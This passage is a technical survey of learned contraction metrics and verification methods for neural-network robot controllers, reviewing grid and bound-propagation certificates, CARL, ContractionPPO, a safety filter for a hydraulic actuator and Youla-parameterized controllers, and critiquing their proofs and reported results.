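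Sun and colleagues use conformal prediction to give a different statistical guarantee. They measure the tracking error on a batch of random test runs and take the 95th percentile. The error on a new run drawn in the same way stays below that value with a probability of about 95%. The method works for any controller, but it bounds only the tracking error and does not show whether the loop contracts.

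### Filling the gaps with a Lipschitz bound

The grid check described earlier can extend a result from samples to a whole region. Sun and colleagues applied it to a car model with four state variables. Their Lipschitz constant was 616.8, so if the largest eigenvalue at every grid point were −1, every state would have to lie within 0.0016 of a grid point. They estimated one of the quantities in that constant by taking the steepest gradient found at 10,000 random points. The gradient could be steeper elsewhere, so their check is not a proof, although the method can give one when every constant is a true upper bound.

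Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, computes such upper bounds and rounds all arithmetic in the safe direction. The method alternates between training a metric and verifying it on a grid, adding points that fail to the training data. The main test system is dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = −x₂ + x₁², with x₁ and x₂ each between −2 and 2. The target contraction rate is 0.4.

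With 121 grid points per axis and a fixed training margin, 19 of 20 runs got stuck. The learner was trained to a smaller margin than the verifier required, so its loss could reach zero while the verifier still rejected the metric. Preciado then raised the training margin above the verifier's requirement, and all 20 runs failed. Training to the higher margin produced metrics that varied more steeply, which raised the Lipschitz bound and therefore the margin the verifier required. In the worst run, the bound grew by a factor of nearly ten million. With a finer grid of 2,001 points per axis, about four million in all, 19 of 20 runs succeeded.

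A small neural metric with six hidden units was harder to certify. It needed a grid of 8,001 points per axis, or 64 million points in total, and only 13 of 20 runs succeeded. Preciado also shows that the constant metric diag(12, 1) certifies the same rate on the same square, with a proof that takes a few lines of algebra. A constant metric is therefore worth trying before training a neural one.

Preciado estimates that the number of grid points would rise from about 250,000 for two states to 4 × 10¹⁷ for six if the ratio of margin to Lipschitz bound stayed the same. That many points rules out uniform grids for most robots.

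### Computing bounds over a whole region

The box method of Harapanahalli and colleagues uses bound propagation and needs no such grid. It takes a box of states, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable, and follows the calculation of the contraction condition step by step, replacing each number with a range. For example, if p lies between 1 and 2 and q between −1 and 3, then p + q lies between 0 and 5. The final range is guaranteed to contain every value that the calculation could produce for any state in the box. If the condition holds throughout that range, it holds at every state in the box.

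If the final range includes violations, the result is inconclusive, because there may be a real violation or the range may be too wide. Splitting the box into smaller ones usually narrows the ranges. Harapanahalli and colleagues also use a tighter variant, linear bound propagation, which bounds each intermediate quantity above and below by linear functions of the state instead of constants.

Ranges become too wide mainly because of the dependency problem, in which simple bound propagation treats each appearance of a variable in a formula as a separate variable. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x gets the range −1 to 1, although it is always 0. Linear bounds remove this error for sums but only reduce it for products. The contraction condition contains the metric and the Jacobian several times, so a poor arrangement of the formula can make a valid certificate impossible to verify.

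Harapanahalli and colleagues therefore rearrange it. Their network outputs a triangular matrix R, and the metric is M = RᵀR + aI, where a > 0 keeps it positive definite. Let Ṙ be the rate of change of R along a trajectory, and J the Jacobian of the closed loop. They define

G = a(J + λI) + Rᵀ[Ṙ + R(J + λI)].

G is not symmetric, but G + Gᵀ equals JᵀM + MJ + Ṁ + 2λM, the left side of the contraction condition. The loop therefore contracts at rate λ in the region exactly when vᵀGv ≤ 0 for every state in the region and every direction v. The advantage of G is that it repeats fewer variables, because it adds Ṙ to R(J + λI) before multiplying by Rᵀ.

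A case with one state variable shows the effect. Take a = 0 and λ = 0.5, and suppose that R lies between 0.5 and 1, Ṙ between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1. The usual form of the condition is

R²J + JR² + RṘ + ṘR + 2λR².

The first two terms together range from −2 to 2, the next two from −4 to −1.5, and the last from 0.25 to 1. Adding the limits gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, so the check fails because the upper limit is positive.

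The new form is 2R[Ṙ + R(J + λ)]. Here J + λ ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, and so does R(J + λ). Adding Ṙ gives −2.5 to 0. Multiplying by R leaves that range unchanged, and doubling it gives −5 to 0, so the check now succeeds. This range is exact, since R = 1 with Ṙ = −2 and J = −1 gives −5, and R = 1 with Ṙ = −1.5 and J = 1 gives 0. The excess in the first calculation therefore came entirely from the way the formula was written.

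### From ranges to a proof

For n states, bound propagation gives a range for each of the n² entries of G. Every matrix within those ranges must satisfy the condition. Checking only the corners, where each entry takes its lowest or highest value, is enough, but there are 2 to the power n² of them, or about 10³⁰ for ten states.

A 1994 theorem by Jiri Rohn reduces the number of matrices to check to 2ⁿ. vᵀGv is the sum of the terms vᵢGᵢⱼvⱼ. For a given direction v, the worst case takes the highest value of Gᵢⱼ when vᵢ and vⱼ have the same sign, and the lowest value when their signs differ. The worst matrix therefore depends only on the signs of the n components of v, which have 2ⁿ possible combinations. For ten states that gives 1,024 matrices, which a graphics processor can check in parallel. Reversing every sign gives the same matrix, so half of them would suffice, but halving the number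 only allows one more state for the same amount of computation.

The training loss is the largest eigenvalue found in these checks, counted only when it is positive, plus any amount by which the metric exceeds a chosen upper bound. Gradient descent can reduce this loss. When the loss reaches zero on every box, the whole region satisfies the contraction condition, whereas a zero loss in C3M covers only the sampled points.

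This method's predecessor, in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, needs only one eigenvalue calculation per box. It replaces each off-diagonal entry of the contraction matrix with the largest absolute value that the entry can take. This takes much less computation for large systems, but it can reject matrices that meet the condition. For example, a ten-by-ten matrix with −1 in every position is negative semidefinite, but the test rejects it because making its off-diagonal entries positive gives it an eigenvalue of 8.

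### The ten-state drone

Harapanahalli and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated quadrotor. Its ten state variables are three positions, three velocities, the thrust and three angles. The policy sets the rates at which the thrust and the angles change. The certified region includes positions from −10 to 10 and velocities from −5 to 5 on each axis, thrust from two thirds to four thirds of the quadrotor's weight, roll and pitch within ±22.5 degrees, and yaw within ±90 degrees.

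The researchers began training the two small networks on a box one hundredth of the final size in each dimension and enlarged the box whenever the loss reached zero. At each size, they split the box into 100 parts by dividing roll and pitch into ten intervals each. Splitting all ten variables this way would have produced ten billion parts. Training took 10,479 steps and 644 seconds, including 62 seconds to compile the program.

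The resulting certificate covers a large region, but its guarantees are weak. The contraction rate is 0.1 and the metric's eigenvalues lie between 1 and 50, so the overshoot factor can reach √50, or about 7.1. It takes about 20 seconds before the bound guarantees that two trajectories are closer, in ordinary distance, than they were at the start. A constant disturbance of size d gives an error bound of about 71d. In SI units, a disturbance of 0.006 metres per second squared would give a bound larger than the permitted tilt of 0.39 radians.

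The paper also does not prove that the certified region is forward invariant, which is one of three gaps between that region and a guarantee about flights. Trajectories that start inside the region might leave it, and the contraction bound would then no longer apply. The paper gives a condition that keeps them inside, but for a drone hovering in the middle of the region, the simplest version covers only starting states within 0.39 / 7.1, or about 0.055, of the hover. For an error in position alone, that is about 5.5 centimetres. A version based on distance in the metric may cover more, but checking it requires a search for shortest curves.

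The second gap is that the proof assumes thrust and angles can change as fast as the policy's formula requires, but real motors have limits. The third is that the proof covers the drone's equations as written and doesn't account for modelling error.

In simulation, the controller performed much better than these bounds suggest. It followed a knot-shaped path from 100 random starting states in the certified region. Some trajectories left the region but returned and converged to the path. Harapanahalli and colleagues suggest that training with loose bounds may have produced a more robust controller than they could certify. The simulations support good behaviour outside the region for this path, but the proof does not cover it.

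*Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) closes the first gap for small systems. It uses a Lyapunov function to prove that trajectories cannot leave a set, then verifies contraction inside that set. The method works in discrete time, where the distance shrinks by a factor ρ below 1 at each step. For steps of h seconds, this corresponds to a rate λ = −ln(ρ)/h. The method compares nearby pairs of states directly, so it needs no Jacobian and also works for ReLU policies, whose slopes jump. But searching over pairs doubles the number of variables the verifier must cover. The paper presents the first verified neural contraction metric for a pendulum controlled by a neural network.

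### How far verification scales

The number of corner checks doubles with every added state variable. A four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints has 36 state variables: the position and orientation of its body, its joint angles, and the rates of change of all of these. Each box therefore requires 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, matrix checks. If each step of the drone's training covered all 100 boxes, the computer checked about 1.8 million matrices per second for the contraction condition. At that speed, one pass over 100 boxes for the four-legged robot would take about six weeks, even if the larger matrices took no longer to check. The drone's training took more than 10,000 such passes.

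The faster eigenvalue test avoids the corner checks, but its looser bounds may require many more boxes. The number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the number of variables that need splitting. Few variables needed splitting for the drone because its equations are nonlinear only in thrust, roll and pitch. A walking robot's equations, however, are nonlinear in most of its joint angles and change abruptly when a foot touches the ground.

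| Work | System | State variables | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Car with learned policy | 4 | Grid, with one constant estimated |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Pendulum with learned policy | 2 | Bounds over pairs of nearby states |
| Davydov | Inverted pendulum with learned policy | 2 | Bounds over boxes, one eigenvalue each |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Drone with learned policy | 10 | Bounds over 100 boxes, 1,024 corners each |
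| Preciado | Test systems without a controller | 2 or 3 | Grids and adaptively split boxes |

Preciado's paper appeared in November 2026, eight months after the drone result. Its adaptive method avoids a uniform grid by splitting only the boxes that fail, but the number of boxes can still grow exponentially in the worst case. No published work appears to verify a learned contraction metric for more than ten states.

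A Lyapunov function has to satisfy a simpler condition than a contraction metric does. In discrete time, the verifier only has to show that the function's value decreases from each state to the next, away from the target. It doesn't have to check a matrix or bound the slope of the policy, as it would for contraction. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier does this. The verifier computes linear bounds over a box of states and splits the box if the bounds are inconclusive, handling tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It can also check contraction conditions.

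Even with these advantages, verified Lyapunov controllers remain small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Lyapunov benchmark based on a drone that moves in a vertical plane. A shallow ReLU network replaces the drone's equations to make verification easier, so a proof applies to the network and not directly to the equations. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) presents a faster verifier and tests it on six systems, but notes that the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of states and can eventually become prohibitive. The main difficulty is therefore covering a high-dimensional region, which a simpler condition postpones but does not remove.

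### Renewing the certificate after fine-tuning

Weights that never control the robot do not need a certificate, so an engineer can fine-tune offline for thousands of steps and certify only the final policy. If the robot learns while operating, each version that controls it needs a valid certificate.

A small change may fit within the margin of the old certificate, as the previous section showed. Preciado states the condition in constants that a verifier can compute. Suppose the old contraction matrix has all its eigenvalues at or below −η, and fine-tuning changes the closed loop's velocity by at most δ₀ and its Jacobian by at most δ₁. The old metric still certifies the old rate if

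μδ₀ + 2m₂δ₁ < η,

where m₂ is the upper bound on the metric and μ limits how quickly the metric varies with the state. In Preciado's two-state example, η = 0.0386 and m₂ = 5.94, so a Jacobian change of about 0.003 would use up the whole margin. This is very conservative. Preciado perturbed the system by up to four times the permitted amount, and the contraction condition still held at every point tested. An engineer who accepts a lower contraction rate can also allow a larger change.

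Repeating the full check with the old metric is usually less conservative, and for the drone it would be quick. After compilation, each training step took about 0.06 seconds on average, including the bounds, the corner checks and the weight updates, so one more check of the same kind should take no longer. The metric can also keep training during fine-tuning, with the certification loss added to the loss for the new task. The engineer would then deploy only versions whose certification loss is zero.

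Harapanahalli and colleagues did not test this, since their 644 seconds of training optimized only for contraction, with no term for energy use, speed or any other measure of performance. Adding a task could make the certification loss harder to reduce to zero, and a policy that performs the new task well may not be certifiable with the available networks and bounds.

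## Reinforcement learning with a contraction reward, penalty or filter

Reinforcement learning starts from the task. Researchers have tried to add contraction through the reward, a penalty in the training loss, and a filter that corrects each action before it reaches the plant.

### Why high reward does not imply contraction

For some tasks, a policy that earns the highest possible reward does not contract. Suppose a wheeled robot must take the shortest path to a charging station behind a pillar. Two robots start a millimetre apart, one on each side of the line through the pillar and the station. One passes the pillar on the left and the other on the right, so they separate by at least the pillar's width before meeting at the station. Starting them closer together does not reduce that separation, so no fixed overshoot factor can bound it by a multiple of their starting distance, as contraction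 requires.

If the task is to follow a reference, the optimal policy may well contract, but losing contraction hardly changes the reward. In the earlier example of the scalar plant dx/dt = x + u, with the policy u = −3x plus the wave 0.01·sin(1000x) that destroyed contraction, the state comes to rest about 0.0026 from its target. A reward of 1/(1 + x²) is 1 at the target and about 0.999993 at that resting point. Random exploration usually changes the reward by far more than this, so training gets almost no signal to remove the wave. Rewards that leave out part of the state give even less information, as with Young and Pugeault's walking policies, where the reward covered only the torso.

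### CARL: measuring the reward in the metric

Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, put the metric into the reward. Their method, CARL, applies to robots that follow a reference trajectory. If e = x − x* is the difference between the robot's state and the reference state, the reward at each step is

R = 1 / (1 + eᵀM(x)e).

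The reward is 1 on the reference and falls towards zero far from it. Cho and colleagues first tried rewarding the policy for satisfying the contraction condition itself, but this made learning unstable.

CARL first fits a neural network model of the plant to data. It then alternates between training two other networks, a metric generator and a policy. Updates to the generator reduce violations of the conditions for a control contraction metric under the fitted model. The generator outputs a probability distribution over metrics, and a bonus for randomness discourages it from settling on one too early. PPO improves the policy in a simulator, using rewards computed from the generated metrics. The policy has the same form as in C3M, the joint training method of Sun and colleagues.

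The method differs from the "contraction-aware PPO" of *Escaping Policy Contraction*, where contraction means that a language model's outputs become less diverse.

### What the theorems about CARL cover

Both of CARL's stability theorems compare an optimal policy with a hypothetical contracting one. The cost of a step is c = 1 − R, and its length is Δt. The discount factor γ gives a cost k steps ahead a weight of γᵏ. If some policy contracts at rate λ in the given metric, each step multiplies its cost by at most q = e^(−2λ′Δt), where λ′ is somewhat smaller than λ because the cost levels off far from the reference. The policy's total discounted cost from a state with cost c is then at most c/(1 − γq).

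The optimal policy's total cannot be higher. A policy that kept the robot at a constant distance from its reference would have a higher total, c/(1 − γ), so it cannot be optimal. The first theorem formalizes this argument and proves that the distance to the reference goes to zero under an optimal policy.

The second theorem adds that the convergence is exponential if

γ < e^(2λ′Δt) − 1.

The experiments had a target rate of 0.5. At that rate, the limit on γ is at most 0.105 at ten steps per second, the frequency at which a CARL policy later drove a wheeled robot, and at most 0.051 at 20 steps per second. The experiments used γ = 0.99, which would satisfy the condition only if each step lasted at least 0.69 seconds. With γ = 0.105, a cost two steps ahead would count for about 1% of an immediate one, so the policy would hardly plan ahead. Cho and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between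 long-term performance and exponential stability.

However, the same ingredients prove exponential convergence for every discount factor below 1, as long as the cost may rise for a while first. Let Vₜ be the optimal policy's total discounted cost from step t onwards. By definition Vₜ = cₜ + γVₜ₊₁, and the comparison with the contracting policy gives cₜ ≥ (1 − γq)Vₜ. Together they imply Vₜ₊₁ ≤ qVₜ. Since cₜ is never larger than Vₜ,

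cₜ ≤ qᵗ · c₀ / (1 − γq).

The second theorem limits γ only because its proof requires the cost to fall at every step. With γ = 0.99 and q = e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905, the cost can initially rise to at most 9.6 times its starting value. Close to the reference, where the cost is nearly the squared distance, this means the distance can grow by a factor of at most about 3.1.

This extends the theorem to the discount factor in the experiments, but it still assumes an optimal policy, which PPO does not guarantee. If the trained policy's total cost is instead within ε of the optimum from every state, the same steps prove only that the cost eventually falls to about 1.1ε or less, so the trajectory ends up in a tube around the reference. With γ = 0.99 the total cost can be as high as 100, so ε = 0.01 is a ten-thousandth of the possible range. Even then, the policy might stay 0.11 away from its reference in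 the metric. CARL allows metric eigenvalues as low as 0.1, so the ordinary distance could be 0.33. PPO does not guarantee any such bound from every state, because it improves an average over the states it visits.

The reward also depends only on the distance to the reference, so two robots both off the reference may still move apart for a time. A third theorem bounds the average long-run error, with a chosen probability, when the plant model is inaccurate. Its proof assumes that the optimal policy has a lower cumulative tracking error than a contracting policy.

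### CARL in simulation and on robots

Cho and colleagues scored each method by its tracking error summed over a run, relative to the starting error and adjusted for the run's length. Lower scores are better. The PPO baseline used the same reward with ordinary distance in place of the learned metric, so comparing against it shows what the metric contributes. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five training runs.

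| System (state variables) | CARL | C3M | PPO | CARL, narrow data | C3M, narrow data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (4) | 1.07 ± 0.05 | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 1.56 ± 0.18 | 1.47 ± 0.11 | 10.8 ± 1.8 |
| Drone in a vertical plane (6) | 7.49 ± 0.84 | 29.6 ± 6.4 | 12.7 ± 3.8 | 7.87 ± 1.14 | 33.2 ± 12.9 |
| Drone landing (6) | 2.47 ± 0.42 | 2.63 ± 0.44 | 2.64 ± 0.48 | 2.53 ± 0.83 | 3.88 ± 1.13 |
| Quadrotor (10) | 5.55 ± 1.36 | 6.97 ± 1.72 | 5.84 ± 1.13 | 5.75 ± 1.54 | 5.96 ± 1.63 |

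The learned metric clearly helped on the car and on the drone in a vertical plane. On the other two systems, the differences between the three methods were within the uncertainty. A classical linear-quadratic regulator scored 5.79 on the quadrotor, about the same as CARL, but took 30 milliseconds to compute each action, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for CARL.

The last two columns use a plant model fitted to 10,000 samples recorded near reference trajectories instead of 100,000 spread evenly over the state space. This is closer to what an engineer can collect from a real robot. C3M's error on the car rose tenfold, while CARL's rose by about a third, probably mainly because CARL trains its policy in a simulator with the correct dynamics and uses the fitted model only for the metric, whereas C3M uses the fitted model for both. The comparison therefore reflects the benefit of a good simulator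 as well as the reward. With the narrow data, CARL lost most of the metric's benefit on the car, where it did little better than PPO, which uses no fitted model, but kept the benefit on the drone in a vertical plane.

The robot trials removed C3M's disadvantage by giving it the same identified model that ran the simulator for CARL and PPO. Cho and colleagues tested each method on one new path from five starting positions:

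- On a small wheeled robot, C3M failed to follow the path and PPO followed it with visible jitter. CARL had the lowest error.
- On a drone with flapping wings, all three methods had large errors. C3M and PPO soon flew out of the safety area, which ended their runs, while CARL completed more of the path. Here the policy only set target positions, and the drone's own position controller did the stabilizing.
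- On a six-legged robot, with 23 state variables and 18 joints, several of C3M's runs diverged. PPO moved smoothly but with a noticeable error, and CARL was again the most accurate. Training CARL took 18% longer than training PPO.

These trials suggest that a metric-based reward produces policies that transfer well to real robots. Five runs per method on a single path for each robot are too few to establish how often such a policy fails. Cho and colleagues did not compare the policies with well-tuned classical controllers on the robots, and leave that to future work.

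### ContractionPPO: a penalty in the training loss

CARL's reward has no term for anything except tracking. A penalty can accompany any task reward, which is the approach of Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), in *ContractionPPO*. They trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot to do a handstand on a moving platform. PPO trains the policy as usual, and a second network learns a metric M. With e now the difference between the state and a desired state, and V = eᵀMe, the penalty is

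max(0, V̇/V + 2λ + ε).

The penalty is zero if V shrinks at a relative rate of at least 2λ + ε, where ε is a safety margin, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. (The paper writes 2λ as α, and the factor of 2 appears because V is a squared distance.) For example, with 2λ = 1 and ε = 0.2, the penalty is zero when V shrinks at a rate of 1.5 and is 0.3 when V shrinks at a rate of 0.9. The total loss also keeps the metric's eigenvalues within fixed bounds.

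The metric network receives the position and velocity of the robot's body from the simulator, while the policy receives only what the real robot's sensors can measure. After training, the policy runs without the metric. Training with 4,096 simulated robots took about two hours on a desktop computer.

The robot had to stay within 0.8 metres of its starting point. Zinage and colleagues report failure rates over 2,500 episodes, 500 at each of five levels of platform movement. However, the rates in their text differ from those in their table.

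| Method | Failures according to the table | Failures according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| ContractionPPO | 0% | 10% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 20% | 38% |
| PPO | 99% | 89% |
| TumblerNet | 100% | 100% |
| ContractionPPO with a fixed metric (M = I) | 100% | – |

Rapid Motor Adaptation estimates hidden conditions, such as the terrain, from recent sensor readings. TumblerNet is a controller that makes four-legged robots walk on two legs. The text also describes a gradual rise in ContractionPPO's failures as the platform moves faster, but the table gives 0.00 at every level. The project page for *ContractionPPO* repeats the table's figures. Both sets of figures rank the methods in the same order with large gaps between them, so ContractionPPO's advantage holds whichever set is correct, but its own failure rate remains uncertain. If the table is right, the robot failed in at most 12 of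 the 2,500 episodes.

In a wind tunnel, the robot kept its handstand inside the circle in winds of up to 9.6 metres per second, although its training had included no such wind.

### Why ContractionPPO's certificate fails

Zinage and colleagues also present a theorem meant to certify contraction from the Lipschitz constants of the two networks and bounds on the plant, but the theorem is invalid because it contains a sign error.

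The proof begins correctly with the matrix JᵀM + MJ + Ṁ + αM, which must be negative semidefinite. After rescaling by the metric, the last term becomes αI. The other four terms come from the plant's own dynamics, the changing effect of the inputs, the slope of the policy and the change in the metric. The proof bounds each of them by a norm, so if S is the sum of the four norms, the largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix is at most S + α. The theorem and the last step of its proof have S − α instead. The error appears in both an early draft and the latest version.

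With the correct sign, the bound cannot certify anything. Norms are never negative and α is positive, so S + α is always above zero, while a certificate needs a bound of zero or less.

The printed version can falsely certify contraction. For example, the uncontrolled plant dx/dt = x has trajectories that separate exponentially at rate 1. With M = 1, the dynamics contribute a norm of 2 and the other three terms are zero, so S = 2. For α = 3, the printed bound is 2 − 3 = −1, which would certify that the plant contracts. The correct value is 2 + 3 = 5. The printed condition also becomes easier to meet as the required convergence gets faster.

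Correcting the sign in the formula is not enough to repair the theorem, because feedback stabilizes a plant by making some terms negative, and a norm discards their sign. A valid bound would need signed quantities, such as the one-sided Lipschitz constant. None of the theorem's terms measures the difference between the simulator and the robot, although it is called a sim-to-real guarantee. The theorem also assumes smooth dynamics, but a robot's dynamics are not smooth when its feet touch or leave the platform.

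The remaining penalty on sampled states tests only the direction from the robot's state to the desired state, but contraction requires the condition to hold in every direction. The policy also chooses the target joint angles, which are part of the desired state, so it can reduce the error by moving the targets towards the joints instead of moving the joints. Cho and colleagues object more generally that ContractionPPO has no formal argument for why optimizing the combined objective should produce a contracting policy.

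The measured handstands are good evidence that the penalty makes this robot steadier, but there is currently no proof that its closed loop contracts.

### Filtering the actions of a hydraulic actuator

Maitan, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator*, trained a policy directly on hardware. The policy had to make the force of a hydraulic cylinder pressing against a stiff spring follow a changing reference. Small valve signals produce large forces in such a system, so a bad exploratory action can do damage.

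A conventional controller computes the valve current. It cancels the known nonlinear effects and corrects the remaining force error using a proportional gain, which multiplies the present error, and an integral gain, which multiplies the accumulated error. The policy only adjusts these gains. It learned with soft actor-critic, first in simulation and then on the real cylinder. The training settings specify 160 episodes of 1,800 steps, which would take 48 minutes at 100 steps per second.

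The filter checks the contraction condition before an action reaches the valve, and adds the smallest correction Δu that restores it. Let v be the displacement of the state from its reference, and let N = JᵀM + MJ + Ṁ + 2λM be the contraction matrix of the loop without the filter. The filter solves

minimize |Δu| subject to 2vᵀMB·Δu ≤ −vᵀNv.

This is a quadratic program, meaning that it has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. With a single input, the solution is Δu = 0 if vᵀNv ≤ 0, because the condition already holds, and Δu = −vᵀNv / (2vᵀMB) otherwise.

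For example, the scalar plant dx/dt = x + u with the weak policy u = −0.5x has the closed loop dx/dt = 0.5x, which diverges. With M = 1 and a required rate of 0.1, N = 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. At x = 0.2, with the target at zero, the filter adds −1.2 × 0.04 / 0.4 = −0.12. This changes the state's velocity from 0.1 to −0.02, so the state moves towards the target at the required relative rate of 0.1. With a stronger policy, such as u = −3x, the filter would do nothing.

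The hydraulic system has eight state variables: two forces, their rates of change, two pressures, and the position and speed of the piston. Maitan and colleagues set every entry of v to zero except the error in the force on the spring, so vᵀNv is the squared error times a single diagonal entry of the 8-by-8 matrix N. Contraction requires the whole matrix to be negative semidefinite, and the sign of one diagonal entry is not enough to establish that. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 4) and (4, −1) has negative diagonal entries but a positive eigenvalue, 3.

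With this simplification, the correction is always proportional to the force error, so the filter works like an extra proportional gain that switches on when the one diagonal entry becomes positive. As printed, the formula defines the force error as reference minus measurement, which is opposite in sign to the displacement in the derivation. This reverses the correction, so anyone who reuses the filter should check the sign.

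The metric is also only approximate. Maitan and colleagues used a learned model of the cylinder to simulate trajectories under stable and unstable controllers. They trained the metric network to make the contraction expression negative on the stable trajectories and positive on the unstable ones. This teaches the network to tell the two kinds apart, but it does not prove that the contraction condition holds in any region. Computing the derivatives was so slow that they trained the metric for only three passes over the data.

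### Results and failures on the hydraulic test bench

To test the filter, Maitan and colleagues chose the controller's gains at random, including negative values that push the force the wrong way. The system was unstable without the filter and stable with it. The average correction was 0.3% of the maximum valve signal. With a controller known to be stable, the filter made almost no corrections.

In the unstable case, the filter reduced the share of time steps that violated the condition from 74.75% to 37.50%, although the paper describes contraction as ensured after filtering. In the stable case, the share fell from 0.14% to 0.07%. It probably roughly halved both times because the smallest sufficient correction leaves the condition exactly at its limit, where rounding errors make about half of the results slightly positive. If so, the remaining violations are tiny, but the filter leaves no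 margin for errors in the model or the metric.

Those errors matter when the controller is aggressive. With proportional gains above 100, the filter could not prevent instability. Maitan and colleagues suggest this happened because the metric was trained with little sensor noise and because 100 corrections per second may have been too few for such a fast system. They therefore limited the proportional gain to between 15 and 90 and the integral gain to between 5 and 15 during training.

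This makes it hard to tell how much the filter contributed to safe training, because the limits on the gains may have provided much of the protection. The upper limits are the gains of the controller known to be stable, and the policy could not choose the negative gains on which the filter had been shown to work. Rapid switching between stable gains can still cause instability, however, and Maitan and colleagues observed less oscillation during training with the filter than without it.

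They then compared the policy with one trained only in simulation and with the fixed controller at the highest permitted gains. The reference force was a sine wave with an amplitude of 300 newtons, and the errors are root-mean-square values in newtons.

| Frequency of the reference | Trained on hardware | Trained in simulation | Fixed gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz | 5.5 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 Hz | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
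| 1.5 Hz | 8.7 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 2 Hz | 11.3 | 13.0 | 13.0 |

At 2 Hz, training on hardware reduced the error by about 12% compared with both fixed gains and the policy trained only in simulation. At 0.5 Hz, fixed gains were clearly better. The simulation-only policy outperformed fixed gains only at 2 Hz, and by a negligible amount, so the improvement came from training on hardware. This is a good reason to want safe training on hardware, even if the filter cannot yet guarantee it.

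### Protection during and after training

A reward or penalty affects behavior only by changing later versions of the policy. The current version may be unstable, and early versions often are, so CARL and ContractionPPO train in simulation, where a fall does no damage. A filter can correct the first action, so it is the only one of these methods that can protect a real machine while the policy is still learning. How well it does so depends on how good its metric and plant model are in the states that exploration reaches.

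After training with CARL or ContractionPPO, the policy runs alone. Nothing checks the contraction condition or intervenes if the robot enters a state where the condition fails. ContractionPPO's metric would be hard to use as a filter on the robot, because it depends on the body's position and velocity, which the deployed policy does not receive. CARL's metric would be easier to use this way, because it depends only on the state that the policy already observes.

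A filter that stays on after training is part of the controller. Its correction depends on the state, so the closed-loop Jacobian must include the correction's derivative with respect to the state. The condition that Maitan and colleagues impose omits this derivative, so it cannot establish contraction of the filtered loop, even with a perfect metric. Removing the filter after training carries a different risk, because the policy learned from the results of corrected actions and would then act in a closed loop it was not trained in.

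The methods also limit fine-tuning for a new task in different ways. With CARL, the new task has to be a new set of reference trajectories, since the reward contains nothing else. A penalty can be added to any reward, but the trained policy may still violate the contraction condition if doing so increases the reward enough. A filter overrides the action regardless of the reward, which can prevent the policy from learning a task that needs the trajectories to separate, like the path around the pillar.

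None of the three studies verified its final policy over a region of states. Box methods have handled ten state variables, as many as CARL's quadrotor has. But CARL's policy also receives a series of upcoming reference states, and each one adds ten more inputs that the verifier must cover. *Stable modular control via contraction theory for reinforcement learning* (Song, Slotine and Pham, 2024) instead constrains the slopes of the policy, in simple cases through the signs of its weights, so that the policy meets a stability condition throughout training.

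## Controllers that remain stable for every setting of the weights

Song and colleagues' constraint on a policy's slopes is an example of a broader approach, in which the designer chooses an architecture that keeps the closed loop stable for any values of the weights. Gradient descent can then change the weights freely, training can stop at any step, and fine-tuning needs no new proof. However, the designer usually needs a controller that already stabilizes the plant and a model of the plant's dynamics.

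### Reacting only to surprises

Take a plant that moves in discrete steps,

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ + wₜ,

where w is an unknown disturbance. Without control, the state grows by 20% per step. A base controller u = −0.7x makes it halve instead. The obvious way to improve on this controller is to add a network's output to its action, which engineers call residual reinforcement learning. But if the network learns to add 0.6x, the loop becomes xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ + wₜ and diverges.

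The Youla parameterization, a classical result in linear control, gives the network a different input. The controller knows the previous state and action, so it can predict the current state and subtract the prediction from the measurement. If the model is exact, the difference is the last disturbance, wₜ₋₁. A network Q turns this surprise into an extra action, and the loop becomes

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + Q(wₜ₋₁) + wₜ.

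The extra action depends on the disturbance, not the state, so it creates no new feedback. The loop stays stable even if training produces Q(w) = 0.6w, the same gain that caused divergence before. Q can still improve performance. With Q(w) = −0.5w, a disturbance of 1 moves the state to 1, the two parts of the controller together apply −1.2, and the state returns to zero in one step.

Two trajectories with the same disturbances receive the same extra action at every step after the first, so the distance between them halves at each of those steps. The extra actions can differ at the first step because the starting state counts as a surprise. If Q has Lipschitz constant L, the rate is unchanged, but the overshoot factor can reach 1 + 2L. Disturbances of at most d can push the state as far as 2(1 + L)d from zero, compared with 2d under the base controller. Training can therefore increase overshoot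 and sensitivity to disturbances, but it cannot make this loop unstable.

For linear plants, this form excludes no useful controller. Every linear stabilizing controller corresponds to some stable linear Q, and Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021) prove in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* that a neural version can approximate any stabilizing nonlinear controller. If the sensors measure only part of the state, the prediction comes from an observer, which keeps a running estimate of the state and corrects it with each measurement.

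### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Q usually has memory so that it can respond to a series of surprises. When it does, Q itself must be stable for every setting of its weights. With one memory variable, qₜ₊₁ = a·qₜ + input is stable only if a lies between −1 and 1, and a gradient step could push a outside that range. Setting a = tanh(θ) and training θ instead keeps a within the range, because tanh only takes values between −1 and 1.

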